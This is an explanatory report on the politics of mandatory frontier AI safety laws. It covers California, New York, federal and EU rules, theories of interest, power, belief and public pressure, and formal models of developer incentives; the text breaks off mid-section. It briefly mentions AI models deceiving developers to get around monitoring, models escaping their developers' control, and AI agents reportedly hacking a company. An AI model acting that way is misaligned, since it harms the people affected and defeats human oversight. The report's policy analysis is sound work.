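# Power and Interests in the Politics of Mandatory Frontier AI Safety Regulation

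## What mandatory frontier AI safety regulation is and who takes part

Mandatory frontier AI safety regulation is law that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to guard against catastrophic accidents and misuse, and penalises them if they do not. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a less strict version, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes Senate Bill 53 as the first such law in the United States. New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own, and the European Union has rules for general-purpose models. The US Congress has several bills before it but has not enacted any.

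### Frontier models and the risks that developers share

A general-purpose model is an AI system that is trained on a broad body of data and can do many different tasks, like the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. "Frontier" models are the most capable of these at any given time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers mostly use a cruder test, the amount of computation that goes into training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, so developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel. SB 53 has the same threshold. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations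 for its strictest duties on general-purpose models.

Computation is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold can be more capable each year. The FRONTIER Act would direct the responsible official to consider these gains when reviewing the threshold, but would let the official raise the threshold and not lower it.

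A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. The laws then sort these companies by their finances. In California, the heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out two upper tiers for the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

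The risks in question are extreme ones. Under the FRONTIER Act a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill names three routes to such an incident:

- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
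- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Most of the harm from such an event would fall on people outside the company responsible. Some would fall on the company's competitors, who could lose public trust, face lawsuits or come under emergency rules for the whole industry. This shared exposure gives each developer a reason to care how carefully its rivals work.

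One AI company's failure could lead to new procedures for firms that had nothing to do with it. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that members of Congress from both parties proposed bills, particularly after that incident. Two of them, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, cited the hack when they announced a bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for organizations in general on tracking and controlling AI agents.

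The incident does not explain all the legislation, though. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that its sponsors released on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The exposure is also incomplete, because a developer that has an accident may lose customers to a more careful rival, which then benefits.

### Mandatory rules and voluntary commitments

A mandatory safety institution consists of a rule that developers must obey or face a penalty, and the body that enforces it. A voluntary commitment carries no such penalty, even when a company makes it publicly at the White House.

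The clearest recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), which he and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These closely resemble what lawmakers want to require, but the accord's wording is weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by someone who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that the word "will" appears only where they promise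 to meet regularly.

The accord may still change what companies do. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies are to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" for a board committee's review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses either date breaks no law, but under the FRONTIER Act a large developer that failed to hire an auditor could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

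Some rules lie between the two because they make a company's own promises binding. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements, but the developer would choose much of what it must do beyond them when it writes the plan.

### The five main instruments

A published safety framework is a developer's account of how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release or use them, and protects the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one.

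Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, reportable events include theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

In an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks the developer's work. Auditors in a compliance audit check only whether the developer followed its own framework, while independent verification organizations, which are licensed private bodies, assess whether the developer's safety practices are good enough.

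Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government has approved it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

Officials with the power to stop a model can suspend its development, release or internal use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce do this after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time.

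The FRONTIER Act also has a licensing system, but it licenses the verification organizations, and a developer would not need approval before releasing a model. MONITOR would require the developer to satisfy the regulator before putting a model on the market. Under FRONTIER, a model would stay on the market until the Secretary acted, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Frameworks, reports and compliance audits let the company decide whether to release a model.

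### The actors

The large developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They are the incumbents, meaning established firms whose position a new rule could weaken or protect. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, estimates that the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on roughly five companies, but there is no official list.

Smaller developers care most about where the thresholds lie. The same post notes that the June draft counted only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without having any obligations under the draft. The July bill closed that gap with a bottom tier that has no minimum revenue. Open-weight developers, who publish their model weights for anyone to download and run, face a different problem because an order to stop a model has little effect on copies that other people already have.

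Investors have paid for training runs and want the resulting models sold. Chip makers profit from those runs whichever developer succeeds. Nvidia, the leading chip maker, signed the White House accord alongside the developers.

Government includes several actors with different aims. Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). State legislators wrote the existing American frontier safety statutes. Some Republicans have proposed such laws too, including Doug Fiefia of Utah, whose frontier bill died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it as "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast,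 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Washington and the states therefore continue to dispute preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Under floor preemption, state laws stricter than the federal one survive.

These laws would largely create the profession of AI auditor and would require developers to hire auditors. The FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and would require Congress's watchdog agency to report every year on whether the verification organizations remain independent of the AI industry.

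Businesses that build on frontier models want steady access to them, and the bills mostly don't regulate these businesses. Private users matter mainly as voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the midterm elections in which 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, the 56% may include voters who were angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills but had no view on catastrophic risk.

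Company staff often know of a problem before outsiders do. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives them no reporting channel. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this gap in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Staff can also leave and speak out, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026, warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

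Campaign groups disagree about how far to go. The Electronic Privacy Information Center defends state laws against preemption, while Team Human (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology companies in Washington. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate for one consistent national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, supports regulation that includes mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt dangerous models.

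Foreign states take part as regulators and as rivals. The EU's rules reach American companies that offer their models in Europe. China has its own developers, and any government whose rules would slow domestic companies has to consider whether foreign ones will slow down too.

### What is in force, signed or pending

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk explained. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The start date for audits in Illinois comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The federal dates come from LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the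 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Signature 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in effect | First signature 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Annual independent audits begin in 2028 |
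| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | Duties apply from 2 August 2025; European Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, on the Act's own timetable |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in House committees | Introduction 23 July 2026; Trahan's outline of a revised version 19 November 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

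In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for slower AI development. Trump answered on 14 September, as WLRN reported, by asking whether any industry's leaders had ever before sought rules that could bankrupt them. He meant it as a dismissal, but the question is fair. Anthropic and OpenAI both helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, while the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. An account of these politics has to explain who gains from such rules, who resists them, and why competing companies sometimes back the same restraints.

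## Four explanations of why actors support or oppose safety rules

Four of social scientists' several explanations of why companies and governments accept regulation fit frontier AI. In an interest-based explanation, actors support a rule when they expect to gain from it and oppose it when they expect to lose. In a power-based explanation, the rule reflects what the strongest company or state can impose or block. In a belief-based explanation, an actor's position depends on what it and the experts it trusts think about the risk. In a public-pressure explanation, positions follow voter concern, which rises after visible accidents.

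A single event can fit all four explanations. A developer that supports an audit law after a rival's accident may hope to burden the rival, lack the strength to block the law, sincerely fear a catastrophe, or worry about angry voters. The original theories are more specific than these summaries, which makes it possible to tell the theories apart.

### Interest: why small groups organize

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and would all gain. Political scientists had previously assumed that they would. The difficulty comes from collective goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who did not contribute. A tax cut for an industry is a collective good for its companies, because those that did no lobbying pay the lower tax too.

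Under Olson's rule, a member of a group will pay the whole cost of obtaining a gain for the group alone if F × V is greater than C, where V is the group's total gain, F is the fraction of it that goes to that member, and C is the cost.

In an invented example, a safety bill would cost five developers a total of $200 million, and a $50 million lobbying campaign would defeat it. The largest developer would bear 40% of the bill's cost, or $80 million, so it would come out $30 million ahead by paying for the whole campaign itself. The bill would also be worth $10 to each of 100 million people, or $1 billion in total, which is five times what the developers would lose. A campaign for the bill would also cost $50 million. The bill fails because nobody would spend that much for a $10 benefit, and nobody has much reason to give even $1, since $1 would not change the result.

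The largest developer also spends less on lobbying than would be best for the five as a group. If another $10 million of lobbying would save the group $20 million but the largest developer only $8 million, it doesn't spend the money. Olson concluded that small groups usually provide themselves with too little of a collective good, and that the biggest member pays more than its share, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

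The same reasoning applies to safety when one developer's accident can hurt the others. A developer that pays to prevent an accident also protects its rivals' reputations, so each developer has a reason to spend too little on safety, but also a reason to want a rule that makes them all spend.

Group size determines whether one member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. In a very large group it doesn't, so Olson expected such groups to do nothing unless someone coerces the members or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. The American Medical Association, for example, attracted doctors with its journals and help in malpractice suits, and could then use their dues to lobby. In a group of intermediate size, where no member would act alone but everyone notices when someone doesn't contribute, Olson thought it impossible to predict whether the group would act. The roughly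 five companies that would carry the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties could be in this position, or one of them could have enough at stake to act alone.

Olson's evidence was mostly counts of organizations. In a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organizations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These figures show that business organizes easily, but not that it wins. Olson thought that business as a whole, like any other large group, had no special advantage. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied half its money, and the association often failed to stop measures it opposed. For AI, this suggests that a handful of developers will lobby hard over rules aimed at them, while the many businesses that only buy access to their models will lobby much less.

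Olson also explained how companies can be rivals and allies at once. Companies in the same market compete for sales, so each would like the others to leave. When they want a tax cut, they welcome every ally, because one company's tax cut doesn't reduce another's. Safety rules can create either situation. A limit on legal liability would help every developer, while a licence that is hard for newcomers to get would help only those who already have one.

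Olson's theory fits campaign groups badly. He admitted that it was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, whose members work on behalf of other people. In a footnote on utopian movements, he suggested that if someone expects an infinite benefit, even a tiny share of it could justify a contribution. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone could reason similarly about preventing it, but then their belief about the risk explains most of their behaviour.

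### What industries ask for

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that companies often ask for regulation. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Readers came to call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

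Stigler argued that companies prefer rules that keep newcomers out to cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new companies that then take a share of it. He thought this explained why American oil refiners had obtained limits on imports. The limits cost the public $5 billion a year or more, and he suggested that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive if it hadn't had to share the money with new refiners. He also expected industries to seek limits on substitute products and help in fixing prices, but he stressed control of entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

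Licensing under the MONITOR Act could have a similar effect if approval were slow or expensive. But Stigler also noted that an industry never gets exactly the rules that would maximise its profits. Small companies have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they tend to get better terms than their market share would suggest. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions for small developers in AI laws are therefore weaker evidence against the theory than they seem.

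Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. A retrospective in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article and cites his sentence about industries acquiring regulation. For each of 11 occupations, he tested whether its size and the share of it in large cities predicted when American states began to license it. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he conceded that the results were "not robust".

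Later economists softened the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large companies from small ones. Drug makers in the United States must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the costs they imposed led many smaller banks to close or sell. Similarly, an AI safety law might both reduce the risk of a catastrophe and help the incumbents, so evidence of one effect doesn't rule out the other.

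Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added a second group of supporters. Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had set out to save industry from needlessly costly rules. He was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and benefit from laws that close bars on Sundays because drinkers then can't buy a drink legally. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds and argue for them in public, so politicians can please both groups at once.

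In AI, the Baptists would be the safety campaigners, and the bootlegger would be an incumbent that supports a rule in order to raise its rivals' costs by more than its own. The two should disagree over details. The incumbent would want expensive duties to apply to small competitors, while the campaigners should be happy to exempt a small company whose models are not dangerous. The incumbent's support would not make the rule useless, just as bootleggers' support for Sunday closing laws does not stop those laws from closing bars.

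Yandle wrote that "people and their ideas do make a difference" as well as interests, and named officials such as Alfred Kahn, who helped deregulate the airlines. His account leaves out voters, as Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* observes, although anger may move them more than any other group.

### Frontier safety in Wilson's grid

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that industries generally capture regulation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the idea. He proposed asking instead how widely a policy spreads its costs and how widely it spreads its benefits, which gives four kinds of politics. The examples come from a Stanford GSB lecture slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

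| | Costs fall on a few | Many share the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Client politics (rivers and harbors) |
| **Many benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Stigler's theory describes client politics, in which the few who benefit from a policy organize and the many who pay for it hardly notice. In entrepreneurial politics, many people benefit and a few companies pay. Those companies have strong reason to fight the policy, so it passes only if someone, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, rouses an otherwise quiet public, which is easier after a scandal or accident.

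Frontier safety rules look like entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay for audits and reports while the whole public would be safer. But some of the benefit may go to those same developers. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that audits and paperwork cost a company $20 million over three years. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold for "large" companies would pay 2% of its AI budget, while one at the $10 billion threshold for "very large" companies would pay only 0.2%. If customers also paid part of the cost through higher prices, the politics would begin to look like client politics. This argument is limited, though, because developers below the thresholds would escape the heaviest duties and might gain on large developers, and a 2% surcharge is a small obstacle compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

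Auditors and open-weight developers also have concentrated stakes. Auditors would gain customers, while open-weight developers could lose from rules designed for developers who control every copy of their models. A contest between groups like these would be interest-group politics. If safety rules slowed useful products for everyone, many people would share the burdens as well as the benefits, and the politics would be majoritarian.

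The answer also depends on what the bill is compared with. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, notes that Wilson classified a policy change by how it spreads costs and benefits. The FRONTIER Act would impose costs on developers compared with having no law at all, but a federal law that displaced a growing set of different state laws could save them money. Two observers could therefore classify the same bill differently, one as entrepreneurial politics and the other as client politics, and both could be right about the comparison they had in mind. Settling the classification requires naming the instrument, such as an audit or a licence, and saying what would happen if the bill failed.

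### Power: dependence on business and on strong states

An actor's interests explain what it wants, but not whether it will prevail. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in market democracies because governments depend on private companies to invest and hire. A government can forbid an investment but cannot easily order one. If a new rule leads companies to invest less, people lose jobs and voters blame the politicians in office. Politicians who expect this may drop the rule before anyone lobbies against it. Lindblom's essay *The Market as Prison* (1982) stresses that companies cut investment simply because they expect lower profits, without needing to conspire or make threats.

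On Lindblom's account, governments that count on AI for growth or military strength will go easy on frontier developers, even if the developers spend little on lobbying. The theory is hard to test because rules that nobody dared to propose leave few records. California passed SB 53 despite being home to several of the developers, which seems to contradict the theory. But the law would be strong evidence against the theory only if legislators had expected it to drive away investment, and a duty to publish a safety framework may cost developers too little to do that.

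Stephen Krasner, also a political scientist, applied a similar question to states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which covers topics such as satellites and the radio spectrum. He studied cases where governments want a common rule but disagree about which one, whereas other scholars had studied how governments overcome mistrust to cooperate. In a hypothetical AI case, an American audit standard might be worth 3 to the United States and 2 to Europe, a European standard might be worth 2 to the United States and 3 to Europe, and without a common standard each side would get nothing. Both sides would want an agreement, but more trust would not help them choose between the two standards. Krasner argued that the stronger side decides, because it can choose who takes part, move first, or use threats and rewards to change what the others stand to gain.

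International AI rules should therefore reflect the preferences of the states that have the leading developers and control the supply of chips. But a large market is also a source of power, and the EU can set conditions for American companies that want to sell there. So a forecast based on power needs to specify, before negotiations start, which kind of power counts.

### Belief: experts who share a diagnosis

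Actors often do not know how a rule will affect them. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas argued that governments in this situation turn to experts, who shape what governments think their interests are. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and the policies they want. Haas applied the idea to several cases, including the protection of the ozone layer.

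Haas also distinguished such a network from a lobby. He expected the experts to withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence contradicted their account of the causes, whereas a lobby would look for another argument because its interest had not changed.

AI specialists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it. Haas's theory therefore implies that they will have the most influence on points where they agree, and less on how strict the law should be overall. Belief also complicates the interest-based explanation, because a developer who expects an uncontrolled model to destroy the company along with everything else has its own interest in preventing that. Researchers can still partly separate belief from interest by comparing companies with similar finances whose leaders disagree about the risk, or by following one company whose leaders change their minds while its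 business stays the same.

### Public pressure: quiet and loud issues

Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, compared battles over hostile takeovers (purchases of companies against their managers' wishes) in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010). Culpepper found that managers generally got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid no attention. Legislators knew little about takeovers and deferred to people who did, many of whom worked for business. Managers' organizations also had seats in the working groups that drafted rules, and journalists relied on them for explanations. These advantages counted for less when an issue became prominent, because a politician could then win votes by opposing business.

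Stigler wrote that the political system carries out the strong preferences of majorities and disregards the weak ones. Culpepper's argument is closer to this than it might seem, because it is in effect about when a weak preference becomes a strong one.

The Hugging Face hack and the midterm campaign both drew more public attention to AI. Culpepper's theory implies that strict bills will do better in such periods, and that companies will try to win back what they lost later, when attention has moved on and officials are settling definitions and technical standards. Few voters would follow the drafting of the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety plans, for example. But even when voters care a great deal about AI, they may disagree about what to do, in which case a politician gains little by choosing a side.

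### Predictions and the evidence against them

The four explanations sometimes lead to the same forecast, so the most useful observations are those that would embarrass one of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Developers support rules that help them or burden rivals more, and oppose rules that leave them worse off. Those with most at stake lobby hardest. | A developer supports a rule that, on an estimate made beforehand, leaves it worse off. |
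| Power | Rules are weakest where governments depend most on developers. International rules follow the preferences of the strongest states. | A government passes a costly rule over the united opposition of developers whose investment it needs, or the strongest state obeys a rule that it tried to block. |
| Belief | Companies in similar commercial positions disagree when their leaders see the risk differently. Positions shift when expert opinion does. | Companies take the positions that suit their business whatever their leaders believe, and do not move when experts change their minds. |
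| Public pressure | Strict bills advance after visible accidents. Companies do better on details that few voters follow. | Accidents make no difference to the progress of bills, or companies win most when public attention is highest. |

Timing helps distinguish belief from public pressure, because a company that called for binding rules years before voters cared was probably not responding to voters. The details of a company's position also help show whether it is acting from belief or interest. If a developer says it fears a catastrophe but supports only the duties its rivals would find hardest to meet, the stated fear explains little of its position.

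### The circularity objection

A well-known weakness of interest-based explanations is that they can be made to fit whatever an actor does. One can say that Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the New York and Illinois laws to gain goodwill or avoid something stricter, but if they had fought the laws, one could have pointed to the cost of compliance. A theory that no act can contradict explains nothing. Olson saw this problem in his own work. A theorist can always say that people give to charity for their own satisfaction, but Olson warned that the theory is then "no longer capable of empirical refutation".

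Researchers can avoid circularity by determining an actor's interests before looking at its behaviour. Stigler did this in a study of the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short journeys to trucks but faced little competition on long ones, so he predicted stricter limits where the average rail journey was short. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good, because the public would worry less about damage to good roads. He took all three measures from published statistics, without needing to know what anyone had lobbied for.

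Together the three measures accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A state's limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for every extra 100 miles in the average rail journey. Stigler described all three effects as statistically significant, but his figures for road quality and six-wheel trucks fall short of the usual standard. The test showed that an interest-based prediction can fail, but not that industry interests alone produced the rules, because road quality was also his measure of the general public's concern.

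The same method works for AI. Before reading a developer's letter about a bill, a researcher can estimate what the bill would cost the company and its rivals, whether it would slow down newcomers, and which laws would apply if the bill failed. Shared exposure needs the most care, because it could be used after the fact to explain any support that looks costly. A researcher can avoid this by predicting in advance that an exposed developer will want rules that bind its rivals as well as itself, and will want them more after a rival has an accident.

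The interest-based explanation still has two problems. Companies act on the costs they expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Also, for some bills, a careful estimate of the effect on a company will range from a moderate loss to a moderate gain. The explanation then makes no prediction, so neither support nor opposition from the company is evidence for it.

The other explanations also need evidence that is separate from what they explain. If an observer calls an actor powerful because it won, power cannot explain the win. The same problem arises when someone infers a company's beliefs from its position on a bill, or public pressure from the passage of a law. A researcher can instead measure a government's dependence on AI investment before the vote, check what a company's leaders said about the risk before there was a bill, and use polls taken while legislators were deciding. Capture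 is even harder to establish, because a company can benefit from a rule without having turned it away from the public interest.

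## What formal models predict about developers' incentives

Formal modelers specify what each actor wants and can do, then derive what that actor would choose. This is one way to avoid the circularity of many interest-based explanations.

### An illustrative model of five developers

Suppose there are n careless developers, each with a probability p of causing a serious accident in a given year. Any such accident costs every developer L, through lost customers, lawsuits and emergency rules, and costs the public H. A developer can prevent its own accidents by spending c a year on precautions. R is the effect of a common rule on a developer's competitive position, which is positive if the rule hurts rivals more and negative if it hurts the developer more.

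A developer that takes precautions alone prevents only its own accidents. This saves it pL a year on average, so it acts alone only if pL > c. A rule that binds every developer prevents all the accidents, which saves each developer npL. A developer therefore gains from the rule if npL + R > c.

In an invented example, five developers would each lose $30 billion (L) if any one of them caused an accident. Each developer's precautions cost it $1 billion (c) and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point (p). A developer acting alone would spend $1 billion to cut its expected losses by $0.3 billion, so it declines. Under a rule that binds all five, it would spend the same $1 billion and its expected losses would fall by $1.5 billion, so it agrees. Because the developers share the risk, each can refuse to take precautions voluntarily yet sincerely support a law that requires them.

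The five developers face Olson's problem of collective goods, so a promise among them would not be enough. If four kept the promise, the fifth could break it and save $1 billion, while adding only $0.3 billion to its own expected losses and $1.2 billion to its rivals' combined expected losses. It would be $0.7 billion better off. Each developer has the same incentive, so the promise must be backed by a penalty of more than $0.7 billion.

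Competitive effects can strengthen or reverse a developer's support.

| Case | Saving from fewer accidents | R | Cost of precautions | Net gain | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical developer, L = $30bn | $1.5bn | 0 | $1bn | +$0.5bn | Supports |
| Leader, L = $30bn | $1.5bn | +$0.5bn | $1bn | +$1.0bn | Supports more readily |
| Follower, L = $30bn | $1.5bn | −$0.8bn | $1bn | −$0.3bn | Opposes |
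| Any developer, L = $10bn | $0.5bn | 0 | $1bn | −$0.5bn | Opposes |

The leader has two reasons to support the rule, and its support alone doesn't show which one matters. A developer with no exposure would still support the rule if R were more than $1 billion, which is the pure case of raising rivals' costs. The difference between the two motives matters when a rule works badly. If the required precautions prevented only half the accidents, the saving would drop to $0.75 billion. The typical developer would then oppose the rule, but the leader would still support it because it would come out $0.25 billion ahead.

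A developer's incentive to support regulation also depends on which rivals the rule covers. If the rule bound only three of the five developers, each of the three would pay $1 billion to save $0.9 billion. An exposed developer therefore has an honest reason to object when a law leaves out rivals who could cause an accident, including foreign ones, although a developer that only wanted to burden those rivals would make the same objection.

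In the last row of the table, every developer opposes the rule. If an accident in this case would also cost the public $200 billion, its total cost would be $250 billion, including $50 billion for the developers. Precautions at all five companies cost $5 billion a year and prevent an average of 0.05 accidents a year. The rule would therefore prevent an average of $12.5 billion in losses a year, two and a half times its cost. Developers still oppose it because shared exposure makes them care about accidents at other companies only as far as those accidents hurt them.

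The model's weakest assumption is that an accident hurts every developer equally, when careful rivals may gain customers from it. If L is $30 billion for the company that has the accident, the common rule pays for itself, and gives the five companies in the example a shared reason to want a law, only if the accident also costs each of the others more than $17.5 billion.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

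Frontier models often reach users through a second company that adapts them for a field such as medicine, so lawmakers have to decide which company to regulate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled this choice with one general-purpose developer and one specialist.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one company or both. The companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit costs that company more than the last. Either company can walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

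Without regulation, the companies split the revenue evenly and each adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Each company's share is half of 0.5, or 0.25, which leaves 0.1875 after subtracting its cost of 0.0625.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The product is already safer than that, but the floor changes what happens if the developer does less. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that spent nothing would share in a product with a safety level of only 0.25. Under the floor, the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 or abandon it. If they still split the revenue evenly, the developer would do best to spend nothing, and the specialist would do all the safety work for almost no profit.

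The companies foresee this when they bargain. In the worked example, they choose the split with the highest combined payoff, which gives the developer about 88% of the revenue. Each company then adds 0.245 to safety, for a total of 0.49 instead of 0.5. The developer's payoff roughly doubles to 0.37, while the specialist's falls to zero.

The loss of safety in this example is tiny compared with the transfer of money, but it can be larger. If the companies had agreed in advance to split revenue evenly, the model's formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 would lower safety to the floor, a loss of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some floor lowers safety. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety.

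The result reverses when the regulator sets suitable floors for both companies. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because once the developer had met its 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The law works as a commitment device because each company can rely on the other to meet its floor. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

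In 49,686 simulated games where the companies invested in performance as well as safety, regulation again backfired when the floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

If the model is right, a frontier developer should favor weak rules for the businesses that use its models, and may also accept stronger rules that bind both itself and those businesses. Describing a developer as for or against regulation is therefore misleading without saying whom the rule binds. But the model has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't represent one frontier developer raising another's costs. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is plausible for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes but much less so for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

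### Competition among the businesses that buy AI

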